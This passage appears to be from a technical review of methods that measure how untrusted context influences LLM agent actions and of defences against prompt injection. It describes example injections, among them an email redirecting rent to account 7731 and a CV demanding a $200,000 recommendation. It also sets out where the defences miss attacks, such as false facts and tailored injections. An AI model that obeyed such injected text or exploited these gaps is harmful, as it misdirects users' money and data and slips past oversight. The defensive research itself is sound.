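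A large attention weight can have little effect if the token's value vector is short. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the first token, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A head's weights have to sum to 1, so when no other token is relevant, the head can put its weight on a sink with little effect on its output. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector.

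Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while an account number has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The sink adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, and the account number adds one of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though its weight is a quarter as large.

A program could leave the first token out of its scores. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this token never takes in information from the rest of the text, because it can't attend to the tokens after it. But sinks also form later in the context, and these may matter. *AttnTrace* found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and suggests that the model uses them to collect information from the sentence. If so, the full stop at the end of a stranger's email may carry more of the email's content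 than any word in it. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites evidence that sinks can encode global information that affects the output.

Position affects attention too. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured average attention at different distances in several small models. A token 80 places back received 92% less attention than one five places back in GPT-2, 90% less in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% less in OPT-1.3B. An email could therefore get a lower score for appearing earlier in the context, even if it affected the payment as much as a later one did.

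Direct attention weights also miss information that travels through intermediate tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove that an output token's sensitivity to an input token depends on all the paths between them, with the weights multiplied along each path. Suppose the tokens of a payment call give the stranger's email a weight of 0.01, but give 0.5 to an intermediate sentence whose own tokens gave the email 0.6. The path through that sentence has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, 30 times the direct weight. Some methods multiply weights through the layers to include such paths, but the results still don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors or what the model computes between attention steps.

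### Attention as explanation

Researchers have argued about this since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. That paper found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that one could often change the weights without much effect on the output, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recount in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight partly predicted the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that such results did not entirely rule out attention as an explanation.

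Most of that work used models that classify text. Dangal and Shakya tested models that generate it. They increased the models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%, which had no measurable effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed early signs of harm, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Yet in OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of other words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive.

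The experiment is only modest evidence against attention. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and the increase in OPT-1.3B was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, but looked for effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

Attention can be informative if a program uses the right heads. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question about a football match by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended to exactly those numbers in the match report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. An average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

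AT2 (Attribution with Attention) learns how much to rely on each attention head. For each of 2,000 training examples, it removes random sets of sources 32 times, much as ContextCite does. It then fits the heads' coefficients to best predict the effects of these removals. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text), but scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one pass. On three models, AT2 roughly matched methods that run many removals for every response, and it beat both average attention and a simple gradient method. But because AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, it shares the weaknesses of removal methods, such as dividing the credit between copies of a fact.

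*AttnTrace* corrects attention without training. It scores each passage by its few most-attended tokens instead of averaging over all of them, and repeats this on random subsets of the context. The subsets help when several passages would produce the same output. An attention head weights tokens using vectors called keys, so if m tokens have identical keys, none can receive more than 1/m of the head's attention. Five copies of an injected instruction could each get at most a fifth, but a random subset usually contains fewer copies.

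On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, 95% of the passages that this method picked were malicious, compared with 80% for the removal-based method of Wang and colleagues. This method took about 10 seconds per response instead of more than 100. But the test covered investigating an attack afterwards, when the output is already known to be bad. A labelling system has to decide whether any untrusted text mattered at all. A ranking alone isn't enough to decide that, because some passage always comes first, even if none had any influence.

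### What gradients add

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which are possible in a token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the start of the calculation) but not in the word itself. The gradient for one digit in an email shows how the output would change if that digit's embedding moved very slightly in any direction. It accounts for every path through the model, including those through value vectors and intermediate tokens. One backward pass, which works back from the output, gives the gradients for all the input tokens at once.

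In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tokens with large gradients matter. They zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on a test of predicting a passage's last word, the combined score (more negative is better) was −0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, −1.28 for an established gradient method and −1.32 for the new one.

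Liu and colleagues' methods use the whole probability distribution over next tokens, while older gradient methods use only the probability of a single token. Across six models and two datasets, the best of the new methods significantly beat the older ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the older methods already achieved most of the improvement over random choice. Attention sinks affect gradients too, since Liu and colleagues saw raised scores for early tokens and attribute them to these sinks.

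### How GIF measures information flow

GIF measures how much one region of the context affects the probabilities for one output token. Suppose we add random noise with variance τ to every number in the region's embeddings, and the model then picks its next token. Štorek and colleagues define the flow as the mutual information between the noise and the token, which is how much an observer would learn about the noise from the token alone. The flow is zero if the noise cannot affect the token.

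An exact calculation would have to average over every possible noise value. GIF approximates it using three matrices:

- J describes how the model's final internal vector, called the hidden state, moves when the region's embeddings move.
- W converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token the model could write next.
- F measures how much a change in the logits changes the probabilities. It equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities.

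Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

If u is a small shift in the region's embeddings, uᵀMu is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M therefore relates a small change in the input to the size of the resulting change in the output. Its eigenvectors are independent directions in which the embeddings can move, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the output responds to movement along its eigenvector.

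GIF's main score, the capacity, combines them:

½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ).

This is the exact mutual information for a simplified model that responds linearly to the noise and adds noise of its own. If M has one non-zero eigenvalue, 40, and τ is 0.1, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + 0.1 × 40) = ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits.

If the same total were spread over 40 eigenvalues of 1, the capacity would be 2.75 bits, because the output would reveal a little about the noise in many directions instead of a lot in one. The capacity also depends on τ. With the single eigenvalue of 40 and a τ of 0.01, it would be only 0.24 bits. A threshold in bits therefore means little unless the developer also fixes τ, and no particular τ corresponds to replacing one email with another.

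Štorek and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that screens job applicants. The system prompt requires five years of relevant experience, but an applicant's CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows this instruction. GIF estimates a flow of 82 bits from the injected instruction to the recommendation, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the rest of the context.

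### The cheaper trace bound

Computing M exactly takes one backward pass for every number in the hidden state, of which Gemma 4 31B has 5,376. GIF therefore uses the trace of M, the sum of its eigenvalues. Since log(1 + x) is never more than x,

½ log det(I + τM) ≤ (τ/2) tr M.

With the eigenvalue of 40 and τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 nats (2.89 bits), about two and a half times the capacity. The two values are much closer when τ is small.

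A program can estimate the trace without building M. It picks a random vector z, calculates Mz with one derivative forwards through the model and one backwards, and takes the dot product of the result with z. The average of zᵀMz over many random vectors approximates the trace. GIF uses a refinement of this method called Hutch++.

Štorek and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values for 150 output tokens. Even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.957. But its scores had a relative error of 63%, which fell only to 36% at the setting that used the most compute. The estimator is therefore much better at finding the most influential tokens than at determining whether a token's influence is below some limit.

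### What the soundness theorem leaves out

Štorek and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches zero,

true flow ≤ capacity + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof assumes that the hidden state responds almost linearly to small shifts. It first replaces an average distribution that is hard to compute with the model's actual next-token distribution, which can only raise the estimate. It then shows that the expected divergence is (τ/2) tr M plus a smaller error, and finally that the trace bound and the capacity differ only by a term of order τ². Štorek and colleagues checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

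They call this property local soundness. It is much weaker than soundness for labels, because the theorem covers noise that shrinks towards zero, whereas an attacker who replaces one account number with another changes the input by a large amount.

Local sensitivity can be particularly misleading when the model is confident. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a region can change the difference between their logits at a rate of 4. M is then a single number, p(1 − p) × 4², which is 4 when p = 0.5 but only 0.016 when p = 0.999. An email announcing a new bank account could make the model so confident that small changes to the email would hardly affect the payment, even though the agent would have paid the old account if it hadn't read the email. The email could still rank first, because the factor p(1 − p) reduces every region's score equally. But a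 system that dropped the labels of regions scoring below a fixed threshold could drop the email's label.

Duplicated facts are a problem for GIF too, because a payment may be insensitive to small changes in either of two pages that give the same account number. GIF's trace for two regions together is the sum of their separate traces. If both are small, the sum is small, and the capacity can't exceed the corresponding bound. Grouping all the untrusted text therefore solves the problem for removal but not for GIF.

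The theorem also covers only one output token, with all earlier tokens held fixed. A payment call of 40 tokens has 40 scores, and the theorem doesn't give a rule for combining them. If the email determines the first few digits of an account number, the model may be able to complete the number from those digits and a list of known accounts. The later digits would then appear to depend mainly on what was already written in the call, so a program that examined only those later digits would miss the email's influence.

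Štorek and colleagues extend the theorem to the estimated trace, but under their formula, a 99% chance of being within 10% of the true value requires 402 products with M for each region and output token. No version of the theorem covers the decision that follows. In the tests, the program ranked tokens and either checked how many of the top ones came from an attack or passed the top regions to a language model.

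### Tests on three benchmarks

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on recorded runs of agents based on six open models: Qwen 3 in three sizes (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma 4 31B, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B and 120B. They used AgentDojo and MSB (MCP Security Bench), which test prompt injection, and AgentDAM, which tests whether browser agents leak private data.

For each tool call or other action, the program ranked the earlier tokens by influence and calculated what share of the top k tokens came from the injected instruction or the private data. The run's score was the highest share among its actions. The test used AUROC to measure how well this score separated runs in which the agent violated the policy from runs in which it did not. AUROC is the chance that a random run with a violation scores higher than a random run without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

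| Benchmark | Top tokens checked | GIF | Single-token gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| AgentDojo | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| MSB | 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| AgentDAM | 50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

These are averages over the six models. GIF clearly beat the attention scores, which Štorek and colleagues reimplemented from RTBAS. But a simpler gradient method, which considers only the token the model wrote, was nearly as good. Most of GIF's advantage over attention therefore comes from using gradients, not from measuring the effect on the whole distribution.

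Attention did better than gradients with Gemma 4 31B on AgentDojo. The two methods tied at 0.56 when the program checked the top five tokens, but attention led by 0.72 to 0.62 with the top 10 and by 0.94 to 0.80 with the top 50. Few injections succeeded against this model, so the result may be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues' method clearly lost to an older gradient method only once, also on a Gemma model, and they suggest that the model's mix of local and global attention may affect how well gradients work. Attention also led with GPT OSS 20B on AgentDAM, but only when the program checked 15 tokens or fewer.

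The comparison did not include *AttnTrace* or AT2, so it doesn't show that gradients are better than every use of attention. AT2 beat a gradient method in its own tests, although those tests were on question answering and summarising rather than agents.

Štorek and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, identify the influential tokens in a sample of the runs. GIF's AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.5. The gap was largest when the program checked the top 10 tokens (0.87 against 0.74) and narrowed for the top 50 (0.91 against 0.87). GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GIF on the Gemma runs. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $147.90 per agent model, about nine times GIF's $15.98.

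### Attack success is not the same as influence

All these scores use the benchmarks' records of whether an attack succeeded or private data leaked. Štorek and colleagues note that no existing agent benchmark labels which inputs caused each tool call. An injection can influence a tool call even when the attack fails. In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction told the agent to forward an email to an outside address. The agent wrote to that address but sent different text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injection. This warning was correct, but the test treats a high score on such a run as an error.

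The benchmarks also don't test the decision that matters most for label creep, which is whether harmless untrusted text affected a harmless action. In the rent example, there is no attack, and the system has to determine whether it can drop the furniture email's label. Štorek and colleagues did not run agents with labels set by GIF, so their results don't show how many restrictive labels the method could safely remove or how many more tasks an agent could finish.

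One of Štorek and colleagues' examples concerns removing a label. An agent turned private notes into a public Reddit comment that included a neighbour's name but not the address. GIF found no flow from the address to the comment, while attention in the model's last layer gave it 9%. They describe this as certifying zero flow, but the theorem would support that claim only for very small changes to the address, and a different address might still have changed the comment.

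### GIF as a filter for a judge

Influence alone doesn't make an action harmful, since an agent that summarises a web page has to use the page. Štorek and colleagues therefore also used GIF to choose evidence for a language-model judge that allows or denies each action. The judge receives only the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential regions from untrusted or private sources, which are highlighted.

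Across the models and measures tested, this judge scored between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high as the same model reading the whole run. When given only the most influential region, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. It saved only about 19–24% on AgentDAM, because a few large web pages made up most of each run. Weak judges gained the most. Qwen 3 8B's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of violations caught, rose by 9–12%. When given three regions, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than an eightieth of the cost.

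The judge may allow an action even though untrusted text clearly affected it. In information-flow terms this is endorsement, and for private data it would be declassification. Both differ from relabelling an output on the grounds that an input had no influence on it.

### Small models as stand-ins for closed ones

If a model's internals are not public, a developer can give the same context and output to an open model, called a surrogate, and measure influence there. RTBAS did this with Phi-3-Mini, and *AttnTrace* proposes using a surrogate such as Llama-3.1-8B.

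Štorek and colleagues tested a small surrogate model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. They used it to analyse AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B, then compared the judge's decisions with those the judge made when each agent's own model did the analysis. F1 changed by at most 0.7 points and the other measures by at most 0.9, although GPT OSS 120B is about 200 times as large as the surrogate and comes from a different model family.

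Such close agreement could mean that models of very different sizes depend on the same parts of a context, or that the regions were easy to find. If an injection contains the attacker's address and the tool call repeats it, almost any model will connect the two. Also, because the judge makes the final decision, the surrogate could rank many tokens differently without affecting F1. Harder cases would be more informative, such as an injection that changes which tool the agent uses without supplying any of the call's text.

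The comparison was possible because both agent models in this test were open. For a closed model, a developer would have to check the surrogate's results by removing inputs and rerunning the model. GIF's theorem cannot replace that check because it applies only to the model whose gradients the program computes. A capacity measured on Qwen 3 0.6B does not bound how much an email influenced a payment written by another model.

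## Can counterfactual reruns show that untrusted text is driving a tool call?

Several defences against prompt injection estimate influence without assigning labels. When the agent proposes a tool call, the defence tests what the agent would have done with a different context, then allows the call, blocks it or cleans the context. In published tests, these defences stopped nearly all standard injections. But a call that passes may still depend on untrusted text, so passing doesn't justify a trusted label.

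### Removing the user's request

An injected command to send money to Mallory can work regardless of what the user asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect attacks. It runs the agent a second time with the tool results but without the user's request, and checks whether the same tool call appears. This tests whether the tool results alone are sufficient to produce the call.

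Deleting only the user's request works badly, because the model may imitate the tool calls in the history. MELON also deletes the agent's earlier actions, joins all the tool results into one text, and gives the model the neutral task of following any instructions in the text and then summarising it. If the text is harmless, the model should write a summary and call no tools.

The program stores every call from these masked runs, because a masked run has no user task to finish and may follow an injection several steps before the real run does. It converts each call into a vector that represents its meaning. If a proposed call's similarity to any stored call is above 0.8, the program ends the whole run before the call executes. For payments it compares only the recipient and amount, and for emails only the recipients, so a different subject line doesn't prevent a match.

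In the rent example, an email ordering a payment to a new account would probably trigger the alarm, but an email that only mentions the landlord's new account number might not. Without the request to pay rent, nothing prompts the model to pay anyone, so the masked run produces no matching call. The payment depends on both the request and the email, just as the conclusion about Alice and Charlie depended on both texts.

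Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Nearly three quarters of them worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, and MELON checks only tool calls. In another 15%, the real run used information already in the context, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again.

The paper describes the defence as provable, but the proof covers a version that averages the results of many masked runs with different neutral tasks. The error rate of this version falls exponentially with the number of runs if malicious calls score above the threshold on average and harmless ones below it, a condition that an attacker would try to break. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they use the same model and tool results.

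### Comparing the request with each tool result

CausalArmor, the defence by Kim and colleagues, tests whether the user's request or an untrusted tool result contributes more to a call. It does this only for privileged tools, such as those that send messages or make payments. Using a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the program computes the leave-one-out influence per token of the request, Δ(U), and of each untrusted result, Δ(S). The program flags a result if

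Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ.

With the default τ = 0, the method flags any result that supports the call more than the user's request does. A higher τ also flags some results that support the call less than the request does. For example, if the request's support Δ(U) is 0.30 and the result's support Δ(S) is 0.12, the method flags the result at τ = 0.2 but not at τ = 0.

When the program flags a result, another model rewrites it, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the request. The program also puts a placeholder in place of the reasoning the agent wrote after that result. The agent then writes a new tool call, which runs without a second test.

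An example from Kim and colleagues shows why the program must remove the agent's earlier reasoning as well as the injection. A user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice that raised the rent by 100. An injection in the notice claimed that the file was only a preview until the agent sent a payment. The program removed the injection, but the agent had already written that it needed to pay to unlock the file, and it later made the payment. When the program also hid this reasoning, the agent instead looked up the scheduled rent payment to increase the amount. Across all the tests, leaving the reasoning visible increased attack success from 0.29% to 1.75%.

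Kim and colleagues also prove that the chance of a malicious call within T steps is at most

T × m × exp(−(β + γ)),

where m is the number of malicious tools available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right call once the cleaned text is removed, and γ measures how much the cleaned text itself favours the right call. The proof assumes that both are positive, so it doesn't show that the cleaning works.

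### Weakening the instructions in tool results

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rerun the agent with the same request but changed tool results. They argue that in a legitimate task, the request supplies the reason for a call and the tool results mainly supply facts. If the program removes the commands from the tool results but keeps the facts, the agent should still make a legitimate call but not an injected one.

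Another model rewrites each new tool result in up to three steps. It first turns code and structured data into plain sentences. It then turns commands into descriptions, so a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. An optional third step removes claims that one action requires another.

The agent's model then reads the request, its actual earlier actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next calls. Reusing the actual actions at every step keeps small differences between the two runs from accumulating. The program allows the original call if the replay calls the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether to allow it. When a call fails this check, the program blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues the task.

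The judge makes the test more lenient. Its prompt lets it approve a call that is clearly a logical step towards the user's goal, even if the replay did something else with the same tool. He and colleagues warn that an attacker can make a malicious call look relevant to the task. But harmless calls often vary in wording, and GPT-4.1-mini completed 70.6% of harmless tasks with the judge and 64.7% without it.

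In the same tests, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the program used only the first rewriting step, and none succeeded with the first two. Running the agent directly on the rewritten text also stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 61.8%. AttriGuard therefore uses the rewritten text only for checking.

### Changing both in the rent payment

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a masked request with cleaned tool results. After each tool result, the program can replay the agent's next step in four ways without executing any tools. In two of the replays, it replaces the user's request with a probe, which tells the model to check whether the tool result contains text meant to control the agent. If the model finds any, it has to quote the text and state the action the text would cause. Ordinary code then deletes the quoted text to produce the cleaned result.

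Suppose the stranger's email is the last thing the agent reads before it proposes the rent payment. The harmless version of the email advertises garden furniture, and the injected version contains an instruction to send this month's rent to account 7731.

| What the model reads | Furniture email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Request and original email | Pays the saved account | Pays account 7731 |
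| Probe and original email | Finds no command | Quotes the command and proposes paying account 7731 |
| Probe and cleaned email | Same as above, as nothing was deleted | Finds no command |
| Request and cleaned email | Pays the saved account | Pays the saved account |

The main rule uses two scores:

- live score = (does the pending call appear with the request and original email?) − (does it appear with the request and cleaned email?)
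- probe score = (does the probe's action appear with the original email?) − (does it appear with the cleaned email?)

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the program raises an alarm if both scores are positive. In the injected version, both are 1 − 0 = 1. The program keeps the cleaned email, and the agent pays the saved account. Before the payment runs, the program checks that the request, trusted data or the remaining text supports the payment's important arguments. In the furniture version there is no alarm, and the test needs only one extra model call because it can reuse the other results.

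If the agent had read the injection but ignored it, the payment would be the same with the original and the cleaned email, so the live score would be 0 and the main rule would let the payment through. Two other rules cover influence that builds up or appears later. One looks for a trend over three tool results, and the other checks whether the agent is making a consequential call that an earlier probe predicted.

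The trend rule can also catch attacks on the agent's written answer. In one test, a hotel review contained an injected instruction to recommend a particular hotel. The agent's next tool call was the same with or without the injection, but the trend rule still raised an alarm. The program cleaned the review, and the final answer did not recommend the hotel.

A false fact is harder to catch than a command. If the email only gives 7731 as the landlord's new account number, the probe may find no command, so the program deletes nothing and allows the payment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the replays can't determine whether a plausible value is true. AttriGuard has a similar gap because its rewriting keeps all numbers, so the replay may also pay account 7731. CausalArmor could flag the email, since its scoring removes the whole text, but its cleaning model might keep the false number as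 a relevant fact.

### Results with standard injections

All four papers used AgentDojo, with injections written in advance. The table gives results without and with each defence, averaged over the attack styles in each paper.

| Defence and agent model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
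| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 43.8% → 52.7% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 90.0% → 87.7% | 92.8% → 86.6% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 47.7% → 48.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 78.4% → 76.3% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 85.6% → 80.4% |

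MELON also reduced attack success to about 1% on o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and AgentSentry stopped every attack on GPT-3.5-turbo.

MELON loses many tasks because it ends the run after an alarm. Repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced this loss, raising GPT-4o's completion rate to 68.7% under attack and 76.3% without attacks. Zhang and colleagues directly measured the effect of stopping in AgentDojo's office setting, where AgentSentry completed 92.3% of tasks under attack when it cleaned the context and continued, but only 55.4% when it stopped at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

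The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the undefended model is. Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of these injections without a defence, and it completed six fewer of the 97 harmless tasks with CausalArmor.

The added cost varied widely:

- MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the program can run both versions in parallel.
- CausalArmor added 22–30% to the running time of harmless tasks, because it cleans text only after an alarm.
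- AttriGuard nearly tripled the running time under one style of attack, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- AgentSentry increased the average time for harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds, and the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0.

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39% if the cases are independent. Many cases share the same injected goal, so the uncertainty is larger. The published percentages also imply that each case was tested with only one of the three attack styles. For example, they are consistent with testing only one style on the 140 travel cases.

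AttriGuard did much worse on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where it reduced average attack success on GPT-4.1-mini from 87.9% to 40.4%. He et al. attribute many of the remaining successful attacks to cases where the user's own request asked for the sensitive action, which the benchmark still counts as an attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four defences under the same conditions. With GPT-4o, they found:

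| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

The three older defences look much weaker here than in their own papers. Part of AttriGuard's gap may arise because He and colleagues excluded attacks that only change the agent's text, while this comparison included at least some of them. MELON also did worse in AttriGuard's tests, where 10.5% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded, compared with 1.3% in MELON's own paper. Each team's method came out ahead in its own comparison, so the ranking is uncertain. These injections were not tailored to the defences. When He and colleagues did tailor injections, they defeated MELON in 82% of cases.

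### Why passing the test does not make a call trusted

A label records where data came from and stays with it, whereas each of these tests checks only one action. Suppose an agent summarises a stranger's email, saves the summary to a file and reads the file a week later. A labelling system would still mark the summary as untrusted. A program that had only tested the call that saved the file would have no record of where the text came from.

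The tests also lack the guarantee that regeneration provides, because the model that writes the final call has usually seen untrusted text. MELON and AttriGuard run the original call if it passes, so a wrong estimate can let the attacker's payment through, as it can when a system only relabels an output. After an alarm, CausalArmor and AgentSentry have the agent write a new call from cleaned text, but that text still comes partly from the attacker. If they miss the injection, the original call runs. Under label propagation, a payment written from a cleaned email would still be untrusted unless someone had endorsed the cleaned text.

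A stricter rerun could justify a trusted label. The program would delete every untrusted region, including any of the agent's own notes that drew on untrusted text, and rerun the agent. It would execute the original call only if the rerun produced exactly the same one. The executed call would then match one the model wrote without seeing the email, and for any given rerun, the attacker could affect only whether that call was executed. But executing the rerun's call directly, as regeneration does, would give the same protection.

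All four defences mainly protect integrity. If an agent misreads an ambiguous request and puts a passport number in a web search, there is no injected command to detect. MELON would find that the search depends on the request, and AttriGuard's replay would probably produce the same search. A confidentiality label could stop the search whatever caused the mistake, because it records that the passport number is private.

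However, these tests can allow calls that label propagation would block even if it estimated influence perfectly. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The booking depends on untrusted reviews, so a policy that requires trusted data would block it. MELON can allow it because the reviews alone wouldn't make the agent book a room. MELON raised no false alarms in AgentDojo's travel setting.

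### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

In another AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The bill is 98.70 for a car rental, with an instruction to transfer the money to a particular account. MELON's masked run follows that instruction and proposes the same payment, so MELON stops a task the user requested.

MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues report that in all nine, the user asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. They argue that MELON was right to flag these tasks as security risks because the agent would follow whatever the source said, but the user still doesn't get the task done.

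He and colleagues treat such cases as outside AttriGuard's scope. If a user tells the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker can add an item. They removed four user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their AgentDojo tests, including the attacks that only change text. The exclusion applies only if the user has let the document fully determine the action the attacker wants. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, an injection that makes the agent email Carol still counts as an attack.

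Cleaning can also destroy the information such a task needs. CausalArmor prompts a model to remove all instructions, but in a to-do list the instructions are the relevant content. AgentSentry's probe does not treat an ordinary procedure as an attempt at control just because it mentions an action. This may help explain its low false alarm rate, but Zhang and colleagues still list as a limitation that cleaning can remove procedures that harmless tasks need.

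Rerunning the agent can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one with a different account number, because in both cases the user asked for the payment and the file supplied the account number. The bills differ in who wrote the file, which an integrity label can record if the program can identify the file's source. If the file could have come from anyone, the program can show the user the account number and ask for approval, which makes the payment a deliberate endorsement.

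## Can dependencies be reconstructed from an agent's trace or code?

A rerun tests one call and does not record how untrusted text reached it. Other methods map which inputs fed into which outputs, so that an investigator or a security check can follow data over many steps. They use either an agent's trace (the log of its messages, tool calls and results) or the code of a program that calls a language model.

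Any such map is partly guesswork. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes links that the agent's software logs from links that someone has to infer afterwards. A log can record that the agent read a stranger's email and then paid the rent, but whether the payment depended on the email always has to be inferred. The agent's explanation doesn't settle the question, because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

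### When the model rewrites what it read

The simplest way to infer a link is to look for the input's text in the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that models copied whole phrases from about a third of the inputs it studied. But an output can depend on an input without repeating its text. For example, "fix the login bug" can become "Resolve the authentication issue", which shares only the word "the". A product review can become the single digit 4, and a translation may share no words with its source.

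Looser matching finds some of these links but also creates false ones, because two texts on the same subject resemble each other even if neither came from the other.

### NeuroTaint's audit of finished runs

Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, analyses a trace after the run has ended. A policy file lists the sinks and the sources, which are tools whose results may contain an attacker's text. Besides content propagation and control influence, NeuroTaint covers data that an agent stores and uses in a later session. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and, three days later, copies the figures into a report. The second session's trace contains no sign of the original document.

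The audit has three steps:

1. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the taint along with the content, and restores it when the agent retrieves that content.
2. At each sink, it compares the call's arguments with every source that the graph connects to the call. It looks for a unique code that it inserted into the source, then for shared text, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in separate passages of a long source.
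3. If nothing matches, a language model reads the context with the source replaced by neutral text, such as "No relevant information found". It then predicts whether the agent would still have made the call.

Ordinary code builds the graph and compares the text. A small embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, measures similarity of meaning. The language model judges only control influence. It does this without rerunning the agent, so the result depends on how well the model can predict the agent's behaviour.

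The text comparison is lenient because it reports a match when the shared text makes up 15% of the shorter text. For a 40-character argument, that is six characters, the length of the word "report".

NeuroTaint's judge tests one source at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss control influence when the same text appears in more than one source. NeuroTaint also starts from sinks, so if an email persuades the agent not to pay, there is no payment call to examine.

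### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink. The baseline was a version of Costa and colleagues' FIDES that treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint's errors | FIDES baseline's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
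| Content rewritten over several steps | 42 | 7 missed | 11 missed |
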